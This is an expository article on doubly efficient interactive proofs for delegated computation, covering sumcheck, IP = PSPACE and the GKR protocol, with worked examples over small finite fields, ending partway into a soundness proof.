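# Doubly efficient interactive proofs and delegated computation

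## Background: checking a computation without repeating it

A doubly efficient interactive proof is a protocol that lets a weak computer check the result of a long computation done by a stronger, untrusted computer. In the standard example, a client has some data and a program that would run for months on its own machine, so it pays a server to run the program. When the server returns an answer, the client cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is right. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) mentions dropped data, uncorrected faults and malice as things that can go wrong at a cloud provider. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of the 2008 paper that started the subject, also discusses volunteer projects such as the search for large Mersenne primes, where a participant could report that a range of numbers contains no such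 prime without checking it.

The client could check the answer by running the program again, but that would defeat the purpose of delegating it. It could also use a second server and compare the answers, which helps only if at least one of the two is honest. In an interactive proof, the client instead asks the server questions about the computation, chosen at random so that the server cannot prepare for them, and then accepts or rejects the answer.

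### Provers, verifiers and error

The server is the *prover* and the client is the *verifier*. Both know the input x and the claim to be checked, for example that a certain program outputs y on x. They exchange messages, with the verifier tossing coins along the way, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange is an *interactive proof* if it meets two conditions. Completeness means that when the claim is true and the prover follows its instructions, the verifier accepts. Some definitions allow a small chance of failure here, but most protocols in this field have none. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the verifier will probably reject, whatever the prover does. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false claim accepted.

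*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the purpose of the coins with a small example from the 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that introduced interactive proofs. A number is a quadratic residue modulo 7 if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by 7. Leaving zero aside, the residues are 1, 2 and 4, and the nonresidues are 3, 5 and 6. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is a nonresidue. The verifier picks a secret random r between 1 and 6 and tosses a secret coin. It sends the remainder of r² on heads and of 3r² on tails, and the prover must say how the coin landed. Since the claim is true, this is easy for a prover that can recognize residues, because the remainder of r² is always in {1, 2, 4} and that of 3r² is always in {3, 5, 6}. If the prover instead claims, falsely, that 2 is a nonresidue, the verifier sends the remainder of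 r² or 2r². Both are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so the message carries no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, so the soundness error is 1/2.

The verifier can reduce an error of 1/2 by running the protocol k times with fresh coins and accepting only if every run ends in acceptance. The bound of 1/2 holds for each new run regardless of what came before, so a prover that remembers earlier runs gains nothing, and the error falls to 1/2ᵏ. Ten runs bring it to 1 in 1,024, and forty to less than one in a trillion. Definitions can therefore use different constants without changing what one can prove. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, allows an error of 1/2, and Thaler allows 1/3.

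The coin's secrecy matters in this example, but in most protocols used for delegation the verifier sends its random choices to the prover. Revealing them is safe because the prover has to send each message before it learns the next random choice.

### What "doubly efficient" adds

If we replace 7 with a number N of several hundred digits whose factors are unknown, the honest prover in the example needs either enormous computing power or the factorization of N to tell residues from nonresidues modulo N. This is often acceptable in cryptography, since the prover may have made N itself and kept the factors. A hired server has no such secret. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the input comes from outside, perhaps from the verifier, and that the prover has to produce its proof from the input alone.

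So the definition must also limit the prover's work. Let T be the number of steps in the computation and n the length of its input. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines a doubly efficient interactive proof as one in which the honest prover spends time at most polynomial in T and the verifier spends far less than T. Goldreich's definition is stricter and covers only polynomial-time computations. It requires the prover's time to be polynomial in n and the verifier's to be almost linear in n, which in the strictest reading means n times some power of log n.

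On an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, a program that needs T = n² steps takes a trillion steps. A verifier that needs n·(log n)² steps takes about 400 million, which is 2,500 times fewer. The definition is much looser for the prover. It allows a prover that takes 10T steps, but also one that takes T² steps, which here is 10²⁴ and far too many for a commercial server.

Without the limit on the verifier, the notion would be trivial. A verifier that could run for T steps could run the program itself, ignore the prover and never make a mistake. Every computation would then have a "proof" of this sort, which Goldwasser and colleagues dismiss as "not very interesting". Goldreich points out that the limit on the prover restricts which problems have such proofs. If both parties run in polynomial time, anybody can play both roles and find the answer in polynomial time, so doubly efficient proofs of this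 kind exist only for problems that were already feasible. They let a client move the work of solving such a problem to a server.

The time limit applies only to the honest prover. Soundness must hold against every strategy, including those that no physical machine could carry out. This requirement is useful because the client usually does not know what hardware or algorithms the server has. It also makes the guarantee depend only on the verifier's coins, not on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

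### NP proofs, classical proofs and arguments

The traditional notion of an efficiently checkable proof is the class NP, which consists of problems for which every "yes" has a written certificate that a deterministic verifier can check in polynomial time. Some NP proofs are already doubly efficient. Goldreich's examples include cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. A server searching by brute force for five mutually joined vertices among a thousand may have to go through about 8 trillion sets, but the client can check the set it finds by looking up ten pairs. If no such clique exists, the server has nothing comparably short to show the client. It could write down every step of its search, but reading that record would take the client as long as doing the search.

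Interaction and randomness get around this, but only together. Thaler notes that if the verifier may never err, interaction doesn't help, because the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, which is again an NP proof.

Classical interactive proofs do combine them, and they are very powerful. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, these are exactly the problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. But the theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power, and the honest prover in its proof is far too slow for delegated computation.

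An *interactive argument* is an interactive protocol that is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time. False claims may have convincing "proofs", as long as finding one would require, for instance, breaking a cryptosystem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives some protocols that are sound against unbounded provers and others that are sound only against polynomial-time ones, and it calls these guarantees by their common names, "statistical" and "computational" soundness. The weaker guarantee allows more efficient and more general protocols, but they rely on an assumption, which can be quite mild. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) needs only functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

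Goldreich gives a short proof that some assumption is unavoidable. The best cheating strategy against a polynomial-time verifier can be computed in polynomial memory. If everything computable in polynomial memory were also computable in polynomial time, a polynomial-time cheater could use this strategy, and the two kinds of soundness would coincide. Showing that some argument is not also a proof would therefore show that PSPACE contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, which complexity theorists believed but could not prove when Goldreich wrote. Running an argument several times in sequence lowers the error as before, but running the copies in parallel does not always do so.

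### Circuits and configurations

Before proving something about a computation, one has to write it down as a mathematical object, usually in one of two ways. One is a circuit, a network of gates, each applying a simple operation such as AND or addition to the outputs of earlier gates. Its size S is the number of gates, and its depth D is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Adding up eight numbers takes seven two-input gates in any arrangement. The depth is seven if the gates form a chain, where each gate adds one more number to the running total, but only three if they form a tree, which adds the numbers in pairs and then adds the sums in pairs. For a million numbers, the chain has a depth of 999,999 and the tree a depth of 20. Depth is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors.

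The alternative is to follow a machine step by step. A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine at one moment, consisting of its memory contents, internal state and position in the program. A time-T, space-S computation takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. (The literature also uses S for the number of gates in a circuit.) Since S bits have only 2ˢ possible settings, a machine that eventually stops does so within roughly 2ˢ steps. It may well need that many, so a problem in PSPACE can take exponential time.

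The configurations, written one under another, form a table with one row per step, in which each row follows from the row above by a simple rule. The claim that a program outputs y on x becomes the claim that a table exists with the correct first and last rows and no illegal step in between. A single illegal step can produce a wrong answer, but a verifier that checks 1,000 random steps of a trillion-step table has only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

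### Finite fields and low-degree extensions

The algebraic protocols deal with this by encoding tables so that a single wrong entry changes almost all of the encoding. The encoding uses a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero). For any prime p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 form such a field if we replace every result by its remainder on division by p. In the field with five elements, 4 + 3 = 2 and 2 · 3 = 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 3. Numbers in a finite field never grow too long to send, and picking one uniformly at random is easy.

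Thaler works out a table with four entries over this field. Label the positions with two bits, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and let the entries be 1, 2, 1 and 4. For each position there is a simple polynomial that equals 1 there and 0 at the other three. For (0,0) it is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), for (0,1) it is (1 − x₁)x₂, and so on. Multiply each by the entry at its position and add them up:

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 2(1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂) + 4x₁x₂ = 1 + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

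This is the *low-degree extension* of the table. It gives back the four entries at the four original positions, but it also has values at the other 21 points of the field. At (3,4), for instance, it is 1 + 4 + 24 = 29, which is 4 in this field. The full set of values is:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
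| x₁ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁ = 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The polynomial is multilinear, meaning its degree in each variable is at most one, and it is the only multilinear polynomial that fits the table. Goldwasser and colleagues use a more general version in which each coordinate can take more than two values and the degree in each variable is correspondingly higher.

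If the last entry changes from 4 to 3, the extension becomes 1 + x₂ + x₁x₂. It differs from the old one by x₁x₂, which is zero only where x₁ or x₂ is zero. The two tables agree in three places out of four, but their extensions agree at only 9 points out of 25. In a field with 101 elements, they would agree at 201 points out of 10,201, which is less than 2 percent.

In general, by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d over a finite field F agree at a uniformly random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. (In the example, x₁x₂ has total degree 2, so the bound is 2/5, while the true probability is 9/25.) To prove the lemma, let g be the difference of the two polynomials. It is nonzero and has degree at most d, and we need to show that it is zero at a random point with probability at most d/|F|. If g has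 one variable, this holds because g has at most d roots. If g has more variables, group its terms by powers of x₁, and let i be the highest power that occurs. The coefficient of x₁ⁱ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − i in the other variables, so by induction it is zero at random values of those variables with probability at most (d − i)/|F|. If it is not zero, g becomes a polynomial of degree i in x₁ alone, which is zero at a random value of x₁ with probability at most i/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

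Thaler's first application checks whether two files are the same, and it needs no prover. Alice and Bob each hold a file of a million characters. Each treats the file as the coefficients of a polynomial in one variable, over a field with slightly more than 10¹² elements. Alice picks a random point and sends it to Bob with the value of her polynomial there, about 80 bits in total. Bob compares that value with the value of his own polynomial at the same point. If the files differ anywhere, he notices with probability greater than 99.9999 percent. Without randomness, Alice would have to send the whole file.

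Multilinear extensions do better still, because their degree stays tiny. A table of a million entries needs only 20 variables, so its extension has total degree at most 20. Over a field with about 2⁶¹ elements, the extensions of two different tables agree at a random point with probability below 10⁻¹⁷. However, computing a value of the extension takes time proportional to the length of the table. A verifier has time to do this for its own input but not for a record of the whole computation, so it has to get values of that record's extension from the prover and needs some way to check them.

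### Hash trees

Arguments can also use a hash tree, or Merkle tree, which is built with a cryptographic hash function. The function turns data of any length into a short string, say of 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. To commit to the table 1, 2, 1, 4, the prover hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. The prover sends only the root. If the verifier later asks for the third entry, the prover sends it along with the hash of the fourth entry and the hash that combines the first two entries' hashes. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one it received. For a table of a million entries, the prover sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the requested entry.

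To open the third entry as 1 for one question and as 3 for another, a prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the path to the root. Such collisions exist because the hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, and an unbounded prover could find them. A protocol that relies on a hash tree is therefore an argument rather than a proof.

The tree keeps the prover from changing the table, but it doesn't help the verifier find a single bad entry. A verifier that opened 1,000 random rows of a trillion-step computation would still almost certainly miss one illegal step. In the argument that Joe Kilian built on hash trees in 1992, which Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the prover therefore first rewrites its record of the computation in a redundant format in which any false claim leaves errors in many places. It then hashes the result and sends the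 root.

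## The sumcheck protocol and the cost of the classical prover

Most interactive proofs for delegated computation rely on the sumcheck protocol rather than hash trees. The protocol checks a claim that a polynomial g, with n variables over a finite field F, sums to H over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for any verifier to add up. Instead, the verifier reads 100 short messages from the prover and then evaluates g once, at a random point.

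Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) to verify the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs and is far harder to compute. At the time, most theorists believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP proofs. Babai recounts in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that on 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a proof system for the permanent with several provers who cannot talk to each other. By 11 December the group had a version with one prover, and two days later they e-mailed it to colleagues. Others soon adapted it from permanents to the sums described here.

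### One variable at a time

Let d be the highest degree of g in any single variable, and let H₀ be the sum the prover claims. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial s₁(X), which should equal the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂ to xₙ. The verifier checks that s₁ has degree at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H₀. Then it picks a random field element r₁, sends it to the prover and computes H₁ = s₁(r₁).

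The prover must now defend the claim that g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) sums to H₁ over the remaining variables. This claim has the same form as the previous one but one fewer variable, so the two parties repeat the step with s₂, r₂ and so on. After n rounds, no sum remains, and the claim is that g(r₁, …, rₙ) = Hₙ. The verifier evaluates g at that point and accepts if the values match.

Take g = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ over the field with 101 elements. It equals 1 on the three inputs with two 1s, 3 on the input (1,1,1) and 0 on the others, so the sum is 6. If the challenges happen to be 10, 20 and 30, an honest run goes like this:

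| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4X + 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10 | 41 |
| 2 | 41 | 21X + 10 | 10 + 31 = 41 | 20 | 430 = 26 |
| 3 | 26 | 30X + 200 | 200 + 230 = 430 = 26 | 30 | 1100 = 90 |

The verifier then computes g(10, 20, 30) = 200 + 600 + 300 = 1100, which is 90 in this field, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. The true polynomial 4X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, such as 5X + 1. Two different polynomials of degree one agree at no more than one point, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the new claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept the false sum. After any other challenge, the prover has to defend another false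 claim. At the challenge 10, its polynomial gives 51, while the true value is 41. The prover can then send 31X + 10, which passes the second check and gives 24 at the challenge 20, while the true value is 26. In the third round, 28X + 99 also passes and gives 30 at the challenge 30. But g(10, 20, 30) is 90, so the verifier rejects.

In each of the three rounds, one of the 101 possible challenges lets a cheating prover escape detection, so its best strategy succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.9 percent.

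The prover must send each polynomial before it sees the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 10, it could send 89X + 60, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 and whose value at 10 is the correct 41. The verifier must also check the polynomial's degree. Otherwise the prover could send 4X + 2 − X¹⁰⁰, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 5, which add up to 7. This polynomial agrees with the correct one, 4X + 1, at all 100 nonzero points of the field, because X¹⁰⁰ = 1 at each of them.

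### The soundness bound

In general, the soundness error is at most nd/|F|, where n is the number of variables, d is the degree, and |F| is the size of the field. Katz proves this in *ZK Proofs* by induction on n.

With one variable, the true message is g itself. If the claim is false and the prover sends g, the first check fails. If the prover sends a different polynomial of degree at most d, the verifier accepts only when that polynomial agrees with g at r₁. The two polynomials agree on at most d points, so the verifier accepts with probability at most d/|F|.

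Now assume that the bound holds for n − 1 variables, and let the prover make a false claim about n variables. Again the true s₁ would fail the check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at r₁ with probability at most d/|F|, and we count that as a win for the prover. Otherwise H₁ is a false claim about n − 1 variables, which the verifier accepts with probability at most (n − 1)d/|F|. These two bounds add up to nd/|F|, which holds however much computing power the prover has.

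For the example, the bound is 3/101, slightly above the true error of 2.9 percent. Real protocols use much larger fields. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the error is below 10⁻³⁶. Each of the prover's 100 messages has four 16-byte coefficients, so the whole proof is 6,400 bytes.

The prover does much more work. To find s₁ it needs the polynomial's values at d + 1 points, each of which is a sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹ values of g. Each later round halves the number of terms, so the total is about (d + 1)·2ⁿ evaluations of g, although practical systems have faster methods for many polynomials. This is reasonable if the delegated computation was already a sum of 2ⁿ terms, but it becomes a problem when some other computation has to be rewritten as such a sum.

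### Turning formulas into polynomials

Arithmetization does the rewriting. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, translates a Boolean formula gate by gate. With 1 for true and 0 for false, NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Consider the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. It becomes

P(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁x₂)

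On 0/1 inputs P has the same values as the formula, so its sum over those inputs is the number of satisfying assignments, here 2. The degree of P is at most the length of the formula, and the verifier can evaluate P anywhere in the field by working through the formula gate by gate. A black box that gives only the formula's values on 0/1 inputs would not let the verifier do this. Sumcheck can therefore prove how many assignments satisfy a formula, as long as the field has more than 2ⁿ elements, so that the count cannot wrap around to a smaller number. In particular, it can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, which NP proofs seem unable to do.

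Covering all of PSPACE requires more than counting. The standard hard problem for PSPACE is to decide whether a *quantified* Boolean formula is true, where each variable has a "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) quantifier. Putting ∀x₁ ∃x₂ in front of the formula above makes a true statement, because every bit has an opposite, but ∃x₂ ∀x₁ makes a false one, because no bit is the opposite of both 0 and 1.

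Quantifiers translate into polynomials the same way gates do. "For all x" is an AND of the cases x = 0 and x = 1, so it turns a polynomial Q into Q(0)·Q(1). "There exists x" is an OR of the same cases, so it gives 1 − (1 − Q(0))(1 − Q(1)). In the example, P(x₁, 0) = x₁ and P(x₁, 1) = 1 − x₁, so ∃x₂ produces 1 − x₁ + x₁². This equals 1 at both 0 and 1, so ∀x₁ gives 1·1 = 1, which means true. If the quantifiers are applied in the other order, ∀x₁ produces x₂(1 − x₂), which is 0 at both points, so ∃x₂ gives 0, which means false.

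The interaction resembles sumcheck with a different test in each round. To prove that ∀x₁ ∃x₂ P(x₁, x₂) equals 1, the prover sends 1 − X + X², and the verifier checks that the product of its values at 0 and 1 is 1. If the challenge is 10, the new claim is that ∃x₂ P(10, x₂) equals 91. The prover then sends P(10, X), and the verifier applies the ∃ rule to its values at 0 and 1. After one more challenge, the verifier evaluates P for itself.

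This version fails when there are many quantifiers, because each one multiplies two copies of a polynomial and can double its degree in every remaining variable. After 100 quantifiers the degree could exceed 2⁹⁹, and the prover could not write its message down. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, one can lower the degree without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. Shen's linearization operator does this for a chosen variable x by replacing Q with (1 − x)·Q(0) + x·Q(1). In the example, it turns 1 − x₁ + x₁² into the constant 1.

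The protocol applies this operator to every remaining variable after each quantifier, and each application takes its own round. Suppose the current claim is that the linearized polynomial has the value c at x = α. The prover sends Q(x), the polynomial before linearization with x left free, and the verifier checks that (1 − α)·Q(0) + α·Q(1) = c. The verifier then picks a fresh random value for x. For n quantifiers this adds roughly n²/2 rounds, but the messages stay short. Lund and colleagues credit this method to Alexander Shen, and note that Adi Shamir's original proof kept the degree low with extra dummy variables.

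### IP = PSPACE

In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that the two classes are equal. It is fairly easy to show that IP is contained in PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to compute the best prover strategy and its chance of success. The other direction requires turning any computation with polynomial memory into a quantified formula of polynomial length.

Let u and v be two configurations of a machine that uses S bits of memory. The machine gets from u to v in 2t steps exactly when there is a configuration w such that it gets from u to w in t steps and from w to v in t steps. Writing out both halves separately would double the formula at each halving. A universal quantifier avoids this by stating the claim once for both pairs, (u, w) and (w, v). A computation of T steps takes log₂ T halvings to reduce to single steps, which a short formula can check. Each halving adds a number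 of variables proportional to S. Since T is at most about 2ˢ, there are at most about S halvings, and the whole formula has length polynomial in S and the input length n. The verifier can then check the formula with the protocol for quantified formulas.

### Where the prover's time goes

To run the machine, the prover would only have to follow a single path of T configurations. For given starting and ending configurations, at most one midpoint w fits, and the prover can find it by running the machine for half the steps. But the verifier's challenges replace the bits of the configurations with random field elements. There the polynomials no longer describe an actual run of the machine, and in general all 2ˢ possible midpoints contribute to the value the prover must report.

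Evaluating the formula directly multiplies the prover's running time by 2ˢ at each of the log T levels, for a total of about 2^(S·log T). Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, gives the running time of Shamir's prover as 2^O(log T·(S + n)), where n appears because Shamir's machine keeps its input in its memory. If T is polynomial in S and the input is no longer than S, this becomes 2^O(S log S). MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) and Chen and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^Ω(S log S) for this prover. When T is close to 2ˢ, the exponent in Cook's bound grows to about S².

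The classical prover is also slow for very simple computations. Suppose a program reads a million-bit input, uses only 20 bits of memory, enough to store one position in the input, and stops after about a million steps. Even without counting the input as memory, 20 levels with a factor of 2²⁰ each multiply to 2⁴⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹²⁰. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the honest prover still needs more than polynomial time when the classical protocols are scaled down to problems that need only logarithmic memory.

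Part of this running time comes from repeated work. Cook avoids the repetition with a matrix M that has a row and a column for each of the 2ˢ configurations. An entry is 1 if one step leads from the row's configuration to the column's. Squaring M gives the matrix for two steps, squaring again gives the matrix for four, and log T squarings cover the whole computation. The prover computes these matrices once and looks values up, so its time falls to 2 to the power O(S). Sumcheck connects each matrix to the one before, because if M̂ is the multilinear extension of M, the extension of M² at (a, b) is the sum of M̂(a, c)·M̂(c, b) over all 0/1 strings c of length S.

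Sumcheck leaves the verifier to check the value of M̂ at two points, and doing so separately would double the work at every level. To avoid this, the protocol uses a technique that Lund and colleagues had already applied to permanents. The prover sends the polynomial that describes M̂ along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that this polynomial agrees with both values, then tests it at a single random point on the line.

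For the program with 20 bits of memory, ordinary matrix multiplication now takes about 2⁶⁰ operations per squaring. That is still far too slow for a commercial server, but it is polynomial in the program's running time. With 1,000 bits of memory and the same million steps, the tables would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, and the prover would again be infeasible to run.

For some problems a slow prover seems unavoidable. According to lecture slides from Georgetown University, the prover for counting satisfying assignments needs at least 2ⁿ steps, but nobody knows how to solve the problem faster even without a proof. The prover is slow on easier problems only because the classical protocols first turn them into hard ones. Doubly efficient proofs skip that step and apply sumcheck to the computation itself, for instance to each layer of a circuit in turn.

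## The GKR protocol for shallow circuits

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published the GKR protocol in 2008. It applies sumcheck to a circuit of two-input addition and multiplication gates over a finite field. The protocol starts from a claim about the circuit's output and works back to the input, one layer at a time. The prover's running time is polynomial in the circuit's size S, while the verifier's depends mostly on the input length n and the circuit's depth D.

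### Following one gate at a time

An example circuit over the field with 101 elements multiplies 1 by 2 and 3 by 4, then adds the products to get 14. *Computational Efficiency and Delegation* (Vasudevan, 2021) begins with a naive way to check a claimed output. The prover states the values of the output gate's two children, the gates or inputs that feed it. The verifier checks that these values give the claimed output, tosses a coin to choose one child, and repeats the step there. After at most D steps, it reaches an input, which it can look up.

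A true claim always passes, but a false one usually does too. Suppose the prover claims that the output is 15 and that the products are 2 and 13. If the verifier follows the 2, it finds nothing wrong. If it follows the 13, the prover can say that the inputs are 3 and 38, because 3·38 = 114, which is 13 in this field. The verifier catches the lie only if it picks the 13 and then the 38, which happens with probability 1/4.

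In a deeper circuit, the prover can keep putting the whole error on one child, so that a single path of false values runs from the output to the input. The verifier stays on that path with probability 2⁻ᴰ, so the soundness error can be as high as 1 − 2⁻ᴰ. At depth 20, the verifier would need about a million repetitions for a reasonable chance of catching the lie. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, considers following both children at every gate instead. That catches every lie, but the number of values to check can double with each layer. (A second, competing prover could point the verifier to the false child, which is how refereed delegation solves the problem.)

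GKR still follows a single claim down through the circuit, but the claim is now about one value of the low-degree extension of a whole layer, rather than about one gate. If any gate in the layer is wrong, the extension changes at almost every point, so a claim about a random point is very likely to be false.

### Writing one layer in terms of the next

Layer 0 is the output, and the layers are numbered from there to the input, layer D. For simplicity, assume that wires run only between neighboring layers and that each layer has 2ˢ gates, padded with zeros where necessary, so that s bits label a gate. Adding gates that pass a value along can bring any circuit into this form, but makes it larger. Let Vᵢ be the multilinear extension of the gate values in layer i. The claim about the output is a claim about one value of V₀. The verifier can evaluate V_D, the extension of the input, but does not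 know the gate values in the layers between the input and the output.

Some earlier proof systems assume that the prover has fixed an encoding of the whole computation before the verifier asks questions. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an ordinary interactive proof does not guarantee this. Their protocol instead makes the prover justify each value it gives for one layer with a value from the layer below.

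The circuit's wiring provides the connection. For each layer i, define a function that equals 1 if gate a in layer i adds gates b and c of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. Define another in the same way for multiplication gates. Let Aᵢ and Mᵢ be the multilinear extensions of these two functions. These are the wiring polynomials, and they depend on the circuit but not on its input. For every point z with s coordinates in the field,

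Vᵢ(z) = Σ [Aᵢ(z, b, c)·(Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + Mᵢ(z, b, c)·Vᵢ₊₁(b)·Vᵢ₊₁(c)]

where the sum runs over all pairs b, c of gate labels in layer i + 1.

If z is the label of a gate, every term is zero except the one for that gate's two children, which is the sum or product of their values. The right side is multilinear in z because z appears there only inside the wiring polynomials. It agrees with Vᵢ at every gate label, and only one multilinear polynomial can take a given set of values at those labels, so the two sides agree at all other points too.

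This compact equation comes from *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017). The original version sums over triples of gates, with one more label for the gate in layer i. It makes the prover slower but also works with wiring polynomials of higher degree.

Suppose the current claim is that Vᵢ(z) = v. The prover and verifier run sumcheck on the sum above, which has 2s variables and degree at most 2 in each. The verifier's random challenges form two points, b* and c*, with s coordinates each. The verifier must then evaluate the summed polynomial at (b*, c*), which requires the wiring polynomials at (z, b*, c*) and the values Vᵢ₊₁(b*) and Vᵢ₊₁(c*). Assume for now that it can evaluate the wiring polynomials. It cannot compute the other two values, so the prover supplies them.

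The verifier now has two claims to check about layer i + 1. GKR merges them into one along a line, as the protocol for permanents does, so that the number of claims doesn't double with each layer. Let ℓ(t) = b* + t·(c* − b*), so that ℓ(0) = b* and ℓ(1) = c*. The prover sends a polynomial q of degree at most s, which should equal Vᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)). The verifier uses q(0) and q(1) as the values of Vᵢ₊₁(b*) and Vᵢ₊₁(c*) to complete the sumcheck. Then it picks a random field element t, and the new claim is that Vᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)) = q(t).

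After D layers, one claim about V_D remains, and the verifier checks it against the input. For a circuit with many outputs, the verifier starts by evaluating the extension of the claimed outputs at a random point. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, a wrong list of outputs almost always gives a wrong value there.

### The example in full

In the example, layer 1 contains the products 2 and 12, so V₁(X) = 2(1 − X) + 12X = 2 + 10X. The output gate adds the values of gates 0 and 1 in that layer, so its wiring polynomial is A₀(b, c) = (1 − b)c, which needs no z because there is only one output gate. The prover claims that (1 − b)c·(V₁(b) + V₁(c)) sums to 14 over b, c ∈ {0, 1}.

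The first two rows of the table below show the sumcheck for this claim, with challenges 5 and 7. The sumcheck ends with the claim that the summed polynomial equals 63 at (5, 7). The line through the two challenges is 5 + 2t, and the prover sends q(t) = 52 + 20t, thereby claiming that V₁(5) = 52 and V₁(7) = 72. The verifier computes A₀(5, 7) = −4·7 = −28, which is 73 in this field, and checks that 73·(52 + 72) = 63. It then picks t = 3, which gives the point 11 on the line. Since q(3) = 112 = 11, the new claim is that V₁(11) = 11.

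The next sumcheck concerns the two multiplication gates. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their extension is V₂(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂. Gate 0 multiplies the inputs 00 and 01, and gate 1 multiplies 10 and 11, so the wiring polynomial is

M₁(z, b, c) = (1 − b₂)c₂·[(1 − z)(1 − b₁)(1 − c₁) + z·b₁c₁]

At z = 11, the sum over all pairs of labels is −10·(1·2) + 11·(3·4) = 112 = 11, as claimed. This sumcheck takes four rounds, because b and c now have two bits each.

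| Layer being checked | Claimed sum | Prover's message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 91X² + 97X + 14 | 14 + 0 = 14 | 5 | 47 |
| 0 | 47 | 61X² + 87X | 0 + 47 = 47 | 7 | 63 |
| 1 | 11 | 27X² + 24X + 81 | 81 + 31 = 11 | 2 | 35 |
| 1 | 35 | 94X² + 73X + 35 | 35 + 0 = 35 | 3 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 20X² + 3X + 84 | 84 + 6 = 90 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 82X² + 31X | 0 + 12 = 12 | 6 | 7 |

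The challenges give the points b* = (2, 3) and c* = (4, 6). The prover sends q(t) = 8 + 7t for the line (2 + 2t, 3 + 3t), so the claimed values of V₂ are q(0) = 8 at b* and q(1) = 15 at c*. The verifier computes M₁(11, b*, c*) = 11 and checks that 11·8·15 = 1320 = 7 in the field. If it then picks t = 10, the last claim is that V₂(22, 33) = 78. The verifier knows the inputs, so it computes 1 + 44 + 33 = 78 and accepts.

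Suppose again that the prover claims an output of 15 and pretends that the second product is 13. It can pass the checks at layer 0 by using 2 + 11X in place of V₁, because 2 and 13 add up to 15. With the same challenges, it gives 57 and 79 as the values at 5 and 7, and the merged claim is that V₁(11) = 22, when the true value is 11. The polynomials 2 + 10X and 2 + 11X agree only at X = 0, and the line reaches that point only if the verifier picks t = 48. The chance of moving to a true claim at this stage is therefore 1 in 101, compared with 1 in 2 in the naive protocol. After any other choice of t, the prover has to defend a false claim about layer 1.

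### The soundness bound

In general, the soundness error is at most 5Ds/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. To prove this, suppose that the claim about layer i is false. We bound the probability that the prover passes the verifier's checks for this layer and the claim about layer i + 1 is true.

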